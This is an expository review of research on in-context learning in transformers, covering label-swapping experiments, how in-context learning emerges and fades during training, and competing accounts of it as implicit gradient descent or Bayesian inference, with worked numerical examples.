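Researchers have tried to separate recognition from learning in full-sized language models by changing the labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 examples of a task to models with up to 175 billion weights and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. It fell further, by 3 to 16 points in most settings, when the example inputs were replaced with text from an unrelated source. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible answers and the format, which is largely recognition.

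Random labels contain no rule to learn, though, so a model that ignores them may still be able to follow a consistent rule. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this by swapping the labels in every example, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and the reverse. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would do worse than chance. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the swapped labels. Smaller models changed their answers little. Fine-tuning on instructions made models less likely to follow the swapped labels. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary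 symbols as labels restored the ability to follow swapped labels.

Those models are now several generations old, and recent small models can do what once seemed to require a very large one. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3 models twelve examples with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then the same examples with the two labels swapped. Each time, they measured the log-probability of the label that fit the pattern in the examples, minus that of the other label. The examples and the words' meanings support the same answer when the labels are ordinary, and opposite answers when they are swapped. Half the sum of the two results therefore measures the influence of the examples, and half the difference measures the influence of meaning.

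| Qwen3 base model | Influence of the examples | Influence of word meaning | Result with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

A result of +1.05 means the largest of these models made the label indicated by the examples nearly three times as probable as the other. Larger models had stronger associations from training, but the influence of the examples grew faster with size. In the 4-billion-weight model, instruction tuning made both influences about 2.5 times stronger and hardly changed their ratio, so it did not remove the ability, though it had in PaLM.

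Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reached a more negative conclusion from eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The paper's main measure, a "semantic override rate", was always going to be zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. With eight examples whose labels were exchanged, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on film reviews, compared with 92.5% with correct examples. The exchanged labels had disrupted the model's usual answers without teaching it the opposite rule. Eight examples may have been too few, since *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed many more examples to adopt exchanged labels than to adopt a persona.

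On some tasks, it is hard to reverse a model's answers by prompting. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested whether a model could judge if a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped in the correct answers, prompting alone did very badly and fine-tuning did much better. Answers about images can be easier to change by prompting. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 examples greatly raised the probability of correct answers about pictures that contradict what models normally see, and hardly changed the answers about ordinary pictures.

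Models can also follow their examples too closely. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. Each model saw eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then had to label a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when half the examples had each label. Qwen3-8B answered 42% of the dog questions correctly when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. In Llama-3.2-1B, the activations in the middle layers still favoured "dog" almost every time, but the upper layers reversed the answer.

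Liu then used five nonsense words as labels. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that models retrieve answers from the labels they have seen, and argues that this conflicts with theories that treat in-context learning as rational inference about the task. But if every answer so far has been "cat", or every answer has been a nonsense word, it is reasonable to predict the same kind of answer again, so the result does not rule those theories out.

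Krishna Kumar, Liu and Gao and Gao all tested models with at most 12 billion weights, far smaller than current frontier models. The trend in the Qwen3 family suggests that larger models would follow swapped labels more readily, and *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same tendency in other model families.

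## How gradient training produces in-context learning, and when it removes it

Gradient training can store a way of learning from context in the weights, just as it stores facts there. In meta-learning, as Brown and colleagues described it, an inner loop works out an answer from the context. The outer loop uses gradient descent over many tasks to find weights θ that reduce

the average over tasks of −log P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; θ)

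If the right answers change from task to task, weights reduce this loss by extracting the answer from the examples, not by storing particular answers.

Around 2016, several groups trained networks to classify images from a few examples and deliberately reshuffled the labels for every training sequence, so the networks had to use the examples. GPT-3 also learned to learn in context, even though nobody reshuffled its training text and most words in it keep roughly the same meaning from page to page. When one learning process produces another, the inner one could itself be an optimiser, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls mesa-optimisation. One concern is that its objective could differ from the one used in training.

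### Which training data favour which kind of learning

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the statistics of ordinary text cause in-context learning. Words come in bursts, so a rare name that appears once on a page is likely to appear there again. Most words are rare, and many have more than one meaning. The team varied these properties separately in artificial data made from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each.

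In each training sequence, a 12-layer transformer saw eight labelled drawings of characters and had to predict the label of a ninth. In the basic set-up, a character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the pairing in its weights. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth drawing's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy the label from the context instead. A second character also appeared three times, so the network could not simply choose the most common label.

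Two tests distinguished these strategies. The test of in-context learning showed the network four drawings of each of two characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to the characters at random. The test of in-weights learning used characters from training with their usual labels, but the context did not include the character the network had to label.

A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. It was also stronger when each character had several possible labels, or when the drawings of a character varied more. The team was surprised that varied drawings helped, because variation makes the task harder. But the variation hindered storage in the weights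 more than it hindered copying.

When all characters were equally common, no network kept both abilities, storing characters in its weights and learning new ones from context, although language models have both. Stephanie Chan and colleagues got both by following Zipf's law, making the frequency of the character of rank r proportional to 1/rˢ. With s near 1, the network stored the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. A much larger s removed in-context learning. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow Zipf's law with s near 1, though the best s for keeping both abilities could differ under other training conditions.

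Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never learned in context from these data. The architecture therefore matters too, although Mamba models later learned in context without attention.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, argue that these properties matter because they affect how easily the weights can learn the answers. Their theoretical model combines two predictors:

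prediction = a·g + (1 − a)·h

Here g predicts from the new input alone, using what the weights store, and h copies labels from the context. The gate a lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for each input. Training moves the gate towards whichever predictor has had the lower loss. The error of g shrinks with each further example of an item, but irrelevant labels in the context keep the error of h above some minimum. The model should therefore start using its weights for common items first. Small transformers trained on five common and five rare classes did so, and for a time they used their weights for the common classes and the context for the rare ones.

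Real language models may contain a similar gate. Gao and Gao found heads that detect whether a label has appeared twice, and they suggest that these heads could determine whether a model uses its context at all. Other heads would then weigh the context against stored knowledge.

### In-context learning can fade

Even a rare item becomes familiar if training continues for long enough. Stephanie Chan's team had stopped after 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of experiment for up to 50 million. In-context learning rose to a peak and then disappeared, even though every training sequence was bursty, so copying from the context would always have given the right answer. The training loss kept falling, so a developer could not have detected the change from the loss alone.

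Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline of in-context learning. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and a Zipf distribution with s = 1 delayed it. In-context learning also faded when the team replaced the drawings with token vectors from the LLaMA language models. L2 regularisation, which adds to the loss a penalty for large weights, stopped the decline for as long as the team trained the networks. However, these networks stored little or nothing about individual characters, and in-context learning still faded if the penalty was too strong.

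The strategy that takes over may still depend on the context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller network with two attention layers, trained on sequences of two labelled drawings of characters and a third to classify. Suppose character A always had label 24 in training and character B always had label 25. A test sequence then shows A with label 25 and B with label 24, and asks for the label of another A. Early in training, the network answered 25, following the context, but late in training it answered 24. Yet when the character's training label was missing from the context, the late network's accuracy was barely above chance. Its weights stored the pairing of A with 24, but it could use that pairing only by finding 24 in the context and copying the label. The paper calls this context-constrained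 in-weights learning.

Gibson and colleagues' memorising networks also still used the context to identify a known process. In both experiments, the networks could no longer learn a new rule from context but still used the context to select something they had stored. This resembles a shift from task learning to task recognition.

### Why it appears first and disappears later

Memorising a limited set of training tasks usually gives the lowest loss eventually, yet a network first learns a more general method. One explanation is that it learns the general method faster. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a one-layer transformer that had to label an item after seeing N labelled items, all drawn from a fixed set of K. They approximated the transformer as two independent parts whose scores are added together.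 A feed-forward part memorises the K labels, and an attention part copies the right label from the context. Whichever part reduces the loss first leaves less error for the other to learn from.

In their theory, the time needed to learn copying is proportional to N and does not depend on K. They measured that the time needed to memorise grows roughly as K^0.7. In-context learning therefore appears when K exceeds a threshold proportional to N^1.43, and experiments with the full transformer gave an exponent of 1.41. With N = 100, the threshold was about 10,000 items. Near this threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights tended to end up with either in-context learning or memorisation, rarely a mixture.

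Nguyen and Reddy's explanation of fading requires regularisation, which penalises the network's weights. Once the network can copy, it continues to memorise very slowly. As memorising removes the remaining error, the copying circuit's benefit falls below the penalty on its weights, and the circuit shrinks. Some of Singh and colleagues' 2023 results fit this explanation. In their networks, in-context learning still faded when the penalty applied only to the attention layers, and it faded less when the penalty applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder. But it also faded with no penalty at all, which Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model does not produce.

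The two strategies may also share parts. In the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues (2025), the second layer's induction heads hardly changed when one strategy replaced the other. The first layer's heads changed instead, from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. A new network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given a second layer taken from an ordinary, finished training run. If the slower strategy had fully formed first, however, in-context learning never appeared. The slower strategy thus helps to build a circuit that in-context learning needs, and later displaces in-context learning. The team called this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

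This account led to a way to prevent the fading. In-context learning requires matching two different drawings of the same character, which puts it at a disadvantage once the network has stored the labels. The team removed this disadvantage by including in the context the same drawing that the network had to classify. In-context learning then persisted in the small network, and a 12-layer network showed no sign of losing it by the end of training.

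Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the order by a trade-off between loss and complexity. They compare a memorising strategy, which assumes that every new sequence comes from one of the D training tasks, with a general strategy that allows for any task of the same kind. The memorising strategy is more complex because it has to include a description of every training task. After T training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

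γ · T^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

where ΔL is the extra loss of the general strategy on the training tasks, ΔC is the extra complexity of the memorising one, and γ and α are constants fitted to the networks. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network behaves like the general strategy. The loss term grows with T and eventually wins, unless the two strategies have almost the same loss.

With only three fitted numbers for each setting, the theory closely predicted the outputs of transformers on three kinds of task: estimating the contents of an urn, linear regression and classification. It also correctly predicted that the time until in-context learning fades would grow more than proportionally with D. Its weak point is the measure of complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data, but a strategy that can be written as a short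 program might still be hard for a transformer to implement.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, from November 2026, offers a related explanation by showing mathematically that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. A network therefore passes close to the general solution on its way to memorising, even though the training loss does not depend on how well the network generalises to new tasks.

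Gibson and colleagues found evidence that speed and capacity both matter, but at different levels of task diversity. With fewer than about 94 training processes, their networks memorised the processes before the general circuit could form. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, the general circuit formed first and memorisation later replaced it. Above that, the networks appeared unable to memorise the processes well enough for memorisation to replace the general circuit.

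The researchers tested the first threshold by changing the learning speeds. Slowing the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each process raised it tenfold. The second threshold seems to depend mainly on how many processes the feed-forward layer can decode. This threshold is less certain because the loss was still falling slowly at the end of training, so they had to extrapolate.

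In all these accounts, a general strategy can win early, memorising has the advantage later if the same tasks keep recurring, and more varied tasks favour in-context learning. The accounts differ on whether in-context learning can last indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues expect it to last above their second threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even at high diversity, though they accept that the time this takes could become infinite.

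### Keeping both abilities

In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the conflict to how a transformer encodes its input. They trained networks on Omniglot sequences and examined the vectors for the drawing that the network had to classify. In a network that was good at in-weights learning, the vectors formed a clear cluster for each character but hardly changed when the context labels did. In a network that was good at in-context learning, the vectors reflected the context but did not separate the characters well.

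Their alternative architecture, CoQE, uses one pathway to turn the examples into a vector for the task and a separate pathway to turn the new input into another vector. The inner product of the two vectors gives the answer. CoQE kept both abilities under training conditions where ordinary transformers lost one of them. So far it handles artificial tasks with single-value answers, which are far from generating text.

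The same experiments show that the effect of a larger model is hard to predict because it depends on which part of the network grows. A 12-layer transformer was better at in-context learning than a 4-layer one but worse at in-weights learning. Enlarging only the image encoder, from 64 to 512 dimensions, almost eliminated in-context learning. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, widening the transformer itself slowed the fading of in-context learning, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feed-forward layers led to more memorising.

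### Large language models

None of these experiments pretrained a large language model. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the large vocabulary and Zipf distribution of natural text might delay the fading of in-context learning in large models, but warned that small models trained on ever more data could lose it. Current models still learn in context after pretraining on trillions of tokens, and in the Qwen3 family the influence of examples grew with model size. Text also contains an enormous variety of tasks, and task variety helped in-context learning last in the small experiments.

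Language may also require a model to combine the two kinds of learning, which were alternatives in most of the experiments. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a task that requires both. The network stores in its weights how one token tends to follow another, and infers from each new sequence how much influence each earlier position has.

In the closest test on a real language model, Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, to answer eight questions about where people live. For example, it learned that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then wrote in the prompt that one of these people lived in "Kjheergg", an invented city, and asked where that person lived. The original model always answered "Kjheergg". The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the city it had memorised, and even when it did not,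 the memorised answer had become more probable. Training on a fact can therefore weaken a model's response to a prompt that contradicts that fact, but this effect is much narrower than the loss of in-context learning in the small networks.

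## Whether in-context learning is a hidden form of gradient descent

The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent can mean three things. The first is that a transformer with suitable weights could carry out gradient descent on the examples in its context. The second is that small transformers arrive at such weights when trained on suitable tasks. The third is that large language models, trained on ordinary text, use gradient descent to learn from their prompts. A mathematical construction is enough to establish the first claim, but only experiments can establish the other two. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that researchers had used results about what transformers could do to support claims about what language models do.

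The transformer's own weights stay fixed in every version of the idea. In most of this research, gradient descent would instead improve a second, much simpler model that the transformer represents in its activations.

### How attention can take a gradient step

Suppose a prompt gives two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent could find the rule by fitting y = wx, starting from w = 0, with the loss ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)². The gradient is

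Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10

With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1 and the answer for the input 3 is 3. With a step size of 0.2, w becomes 2 and the answer is 6.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can produce the same numbers. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value directly by its score. Let the key of each example be its input xᵢ, its value be its label yᵢ, and the query be the new input x. The layer then computes

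0.1 × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x) = 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3

or 6 if the factor in front is 0.2. The two calculations agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent adds up the products yᵢxᵢ to get w and then multiplies by x, while attention multiplies each xᵢ by x first. (Grouped the first way, the sum is a small weight matrix written by the examples, which is why researchers also describe linear attention as a "fast-weight" memory.)

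A second layer can perform a second step of gradient descent. Each layer also subtracts the fitted rule's prediction from each example's label. After the first step, with a step size of 0.1, the labels 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The next layer adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the answer, bringing it to 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent would have moved w from 1 to 1.5 and given the same answer.

The step size is part of the layer's fixed weights, so it is the same for every prompt. A step size of 0.2 happens to be exactly right for these examples, but with the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), it would overshoot to w = 4 and give 12 instead of 6. Training can only find the step size that works best on average across prompts.

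The construction assumes that each token contains both an input and its label, but in the text that real language models process, these are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a small two-layer network could handle separate tokens. Its first layer learned to copy information from neighbouring tokens, much as the first head in an induction circuit does, and the whole network then matched one gradient step.

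The other assumption is the missing softmax. With the same keys and values, softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into proportions of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the output would be 3.9. A weighted average of 2 and 4 can never reach 6 unless another part of the network rescales it. Softmax attention is a better match for classification, as Zhang and Cao (2026) show in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*. Let zᵢ be an example's input times its label, +1 or −1, and let the loss be Σ exp(−θ · zᵢ), where θ here stands for the weights of the small inner model. Dividing the gradient by the loss gives

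−Σ aᵢzᵢ, with aᵢ = softmax(−θ · zᵢ)

which a softmax layer can compute directly. Zhang and Cao also proved that training leads a single layer to this solution. However, they trained it to imitate a gradient step, so the result doesn't show that a network would find the method just by learning to predict labels.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more complicated construction for complete transformer layers, with softmax and feed-forward parts. It also gives a construction for a transformer that solves the regression problem by a direct formula, updated one example at a time. Transformers can therefore implement several learning algorithms, and a construction for one of them is no reason to expect that training will produce it.

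### What small trained transformers do

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear rules, with a new rule for each prompt. Each prompt had ten examples, and each input had ten numbers. After a correction for scale, the trained weights closely matched weights built by hand to perform one gradient step. Averaging the two sets gave a layer with the same loss. When inputs were larger than in training, the errors of the trained layer and of a real gradient step grew together. This is strong evidence because the match holds for the weights as well as the answers. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a reason for the match by proving that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step.

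Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. A five-layer network beat five gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues could match it only with a variant they called GD++. Before each step, GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that a single step size suits all directions better. They also had to tune a step size and a shrinkage factor for every layer, ten numbers in all. The match was worse for networks with softmax and the other standard parts of a transformer.

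Akyürek and colleagues trained networks that use softmax on a similar task, with eight numbers in each input, and compared their answers with those of textbook methods. A one-layer network came closest to one step of gradient descent, but the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Those with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which solves exactly for the weights with the smallest squared error.

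We can't tell from these matches which steps the network carries out. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fit the data perfectly, and the deep networks answered as if they had chosen the one with the smallest weights. A direct least-squares formula can find that rule, and so can gradient descent if it starts from zero and runs long enough.

Akyürek and colleagues trained small additional networks to read quantities from a transformer's activations. These networks could recover the sum Σ xᵢyᵢ from around layer 7 and the fitted weights from around layer 12. The results are evidence that the transformer fits a linear rule, but they don't identify its method, because both gradient descent and the direct formula use that sum. The transformer also might not use these quantities, even though another network can read them from its activations.

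Other researchers have proposed methods that use more information than the gradient. Newton's method, for example, divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss. In the doubling example the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5, so the first step moves w from 0 to 10 / 5 = 2, the correct value, and no one has to choose a step size. According to Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Fu and colleagues argued in 2024 that transformers must be using second-order methods, such as Newton's method, to solve linear regression. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proposes an intermediate method, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. Because all these methods still use gradients, they challenge the claim that in-context learning is plain gradient descent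 more than the broader claim that it is a form of gradient descent.

Most of this work uses prompts whose examples are independent of one another, which is rarely true of text. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what happens to linear attention when successive inputs resemble each other. If the new input is unrelated to the examples, a prompt with ℓ examples is worth only

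ℓ × (1 + ρ) / (k + ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the amount of noise in the labels and k measures the correlation between examples, with k = 1 for none. Without noise, k = 2 halves the effective length of the prompt. If the new input does resemble the examples before it, the network can use the resemblance to make better predictions. Softmax attention gained much more from this than linear attention did, in ways that the theory of linear attention does not capture. That is a reason for caution about applying results on linear attention to language models.

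### Evidence from large language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the strongest version of the claim, that in-context learning is "implicit finetuning" of the language model itself. They began with the change that gradient descent makes to a linear layer, Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the eᵢ are error signals multiplied by the step size. For a new input x, this change adds Σ eᵢ(xᵢ · x) to the layer's output, which is linear attention with the error signals as values. They then applied the equivalence in reverse, arguing that attention to the examples in a prompt acts like a change to the weights, and its values act like gradients.

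The reversal drops the softmax, and it also doesn't show that the attention values are errors. In gradient descent, eᵢ measures an error, but an attention value can be any linear function of a token's vector. The values are errors in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, because when w is zero, the error on each example is its label with the sign reversed. Dai and colleagues' algebra holds whether or not the values measure errors.

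Their experiments compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification datasets. Fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, and made one pass over the same examples as the prompt, which held at most 32. Of the wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. But in-context learning was more accurate in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin, and a more accurate method will tend to correct the easier mistakes however it works.

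Dai and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two methods changed the attention layers' outputs. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger. For random changes, it was about zero.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues scaled every output vector to the same length before subtracting the model's output without examples. Suppose two random, unrelated changes each double a vector's length. After the scaling, both differences still contain the same part of the original vector, so their similarity is 0.25, which is higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported.

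Deutch and colleagues then removed the scaling and repeated the comparison on both the trained model and an untrained one with random weights. An untrained model can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows isn't evidence of a learned algorithm. Across five datasets, the similarity of the attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both models. For changes in the attention patterns, the trained model had a higher average similarity, 0.22 compared with 0.15, but the untrained model scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets.

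Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that in a forward pass each layer receives information only from earlier layers, whereas in backpropagation a layer's update also depends on later ones. They designed a version of gradient descent without this backward flow, in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. It resembled in-context learning more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the similarity of the attention outputs rose only from 0.10 to 0.17. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning implicitly fine-tunes the whole model, though they don't rule out a looser correspondence.

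Shen and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, a model pretrained on natural text. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order because it adds up their gradients. In-context learning depended strongly on the order, more so than stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two methods that can take examples one at a time. This difference alone can't rule out an underlying algorithm that ignores order, because other parts of the model may add order effects. Gao and Gao, for example, found attention heads that lower the score of the most recent label.

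Shen and colleagues then compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning with the ten most probable after fine-tuning on the same examples. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news classification task, it reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512.

This comparison most directly tests the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is a weaker test of the claim that the model trains a small inner model, because nobody knows where in LLaMA that inner model would be. Earlier work had suggested the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer as a likely location. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning only that matrix and again found a clear gap, but they acknowledged that they could not search every subset of the weights.

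Their argument about sparsity is less convincing. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's are far less sparse. But rotating the coordinates of the vectors would fill the construction's matrices with non-zero numbers without changing what the layer computes.

The disagreement arises partly because a single gradient step is so simple. After one step from a weight of zero, the prediction is a sum of the labels, each weighted by how similar its example is to the new input. In the doubling example with a step of 0.1, the labels 2 and 4 get weights of 0.3 and 0.6. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced in Qwen3-4B also copies labels according to how well their sentences match the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of in-context gradient descent. *Softmax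 ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may classify by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the product xᵢ · x with another measure of similarity.

On such a broad definition, almost any vote among examples weighted by similarity would count as gradient descent, and the claim would predict very little. Gradient descent becomes distinctive when it takes several steps, each correcting the errors left after the previous one, and Gao and Gao's circuit does not do this.

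### Bayesian inference as an alternative

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the data instead of the algorithm. Documents are usually coherent over long stretches, so a model can predict the next token better if it infers the hidden features, or "latent concept", that the whole document shares. When the input is a list of examples, the model infers the concept that the examples share. In a simple form, its prediction is

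P(y | examples, x) = Σ P(y | concept, x) × P(concept | examples)

where the sum runs over all the concepts that the model has learned. Bayes' rule gives the last factor. A concept becomes more probable if it was common in training and if it predicts the examples well.

Suppose a model has learned only two rules from pretraining, "add one" with a probability of 80% and "double" with a probability of 20%. The example (1, 2) fits both rules equally well, so the probabilities stay the same and the model still favours 4 for the input 3. The example (2, 4) fits only doubling, so the probability of doubling rises to 100% and the answer becomes 6. The model already has the rule and only has to select it, so there is no step size or gradual approach to the right weight.

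Xie and colleagues pretrained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent network, learned in context. The networks also reproduced some puzzling features of large language models. Larger networks learned better in context even when their pretraining loss was the same, the order of the examples mattered, and examples sometimes made the predictions worse.

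The Bayesian account also fits several results from language models. Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels hurt performance only a little, which makes sense if the examples mainly help a model recognise a familiar task. The account can also explain how a model learns a new rule, but only if the model gives some probability to a wide range of rules it has never seen in exactly that form.

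For linear regression, the account makes exact predictions. Suppose the true weights vary from task to task with variance τ² around zero, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². The best Bayesian estimate for a single weight is

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + σ²/τ²)

Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise and the spread of the weights, and each time their large transformers came closest to the estimate with the matching ratio σ²/τ². The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes similar results, in which transformers mimicked the Bayesian predictor even on kinds of functions not used in pretraining.

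The same formula shows how hard it is to distinguish the two accounts by their answers alone. In the doubling example, Σ xᵢyᵢ is 10 and Σ xᵢ² is 5. If σ²/τ² is also 5, the Bayesian estimate is w = 1 and the answer is 3, the same as after one gradient step of size 0.1. A network that stops short of the perfect fit could therefore be taking a small gradient step or allowing for noise.

Goddard and colleagues found transformers that were not Bayesian in the simplest sense. They trained transformers on linear rules with ten weights, and limited the angle between the weights and a fixed direction. An ideal Bayesian predictor that had learned this limit would never choose a rule outside it. But when the limit was about 120 degrees or more, the transformers did equally well on rules in every direction, including those nearly opposite the fixed direction. With narrower limits, they specialised in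 the rules they had trained on, and beat least squares on those rules when prompts were short.

One could still call the more general transformers Bayesian if their prior covers a wider range of rules than their training data did. Goddard and colleagues don't specify what that range would have to be. If researchers can choose it afterwards to fit the results, the Bayesian account loses much of its power to predict.

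Another test doesn't require knowing a model's prior assumptions. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster initially regards every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees two heads and one tail. The forecaster now puts the chance of another head at 60%. A head would raise this estimate to about 67%, and a tail would lower it to 50%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by 60% and 40%, is 60% again, so the forecaster can't expect the estimate to rise or fall on average. This is called the martingale property, and it holds for any Bayesian forecaster when the order of the data carries no information. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate it.

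Strong sensitivity to order is also a problem for the view that a model treats its examples as interchangeable evidence. Xie and colleagues' networks were sensitive to order as well, but they had learned from documents in which order carried information. Language models may likewise learn from ordinary text that order matters, then respond to it even in lists where it means nothing. On current evidence, exact Bayesian inference describes some small networks well but large language models only roughly.

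Both accounts can be true of the same network. The Bayesian account describes which predictions a model should make given its training, while gradient descent is a procedure for computing predictions. A transformer could use gradient steps to approximate a Bayesian answer, and Akyürek and colleagues' results suggest that small networks get closer to the Bayesian answer as they get deeper.

### Context as a change to the weights

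Dherin and colleagues derived an equivalence that doesn't depend on linear attention or on a particular task. Let a be the vector that the attention layer produces for a token without the context, and a + δ the vector it produces with the context. The feed-forward layer begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W, so with the context it computes W(a + δ). The question is whether a different matrix, W + ΔW, could give the same result without the context:

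(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

The terms Wa cancel, which leaves ΔW a = Wδ. As long as a is not zero, the smallest matrix that satisfies this is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

because multiplying it by a gives Wδ × (aᵀa) / |a|², and aᵀa is the squared length of a. All the rows of ΔW are multiples of aᵀ, so it has rank one, like a LoRA add-on with r = 1.

For a two-dimensional case, let W have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), and let a = (1, 1) and δ = (2, 0):

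- With the context, the layer computes W(3, 1) = (3, 5). Without it, the result would be W(1, 1) = (1, 3).
- Wδ is (2, 2) and |a|² is 2, so both rows of ΔW are (1, 1).
- W + ΔW has the rows (2, 1) and (2, 3). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (3, 5), the same result as with the context.

Another token might have a = (1, −1) and the same δ. The first ΔW has no effect on it, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. This token needs a ΔW with two rows of (1, −1). Each token therefore needs its own change to the weights, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every token.

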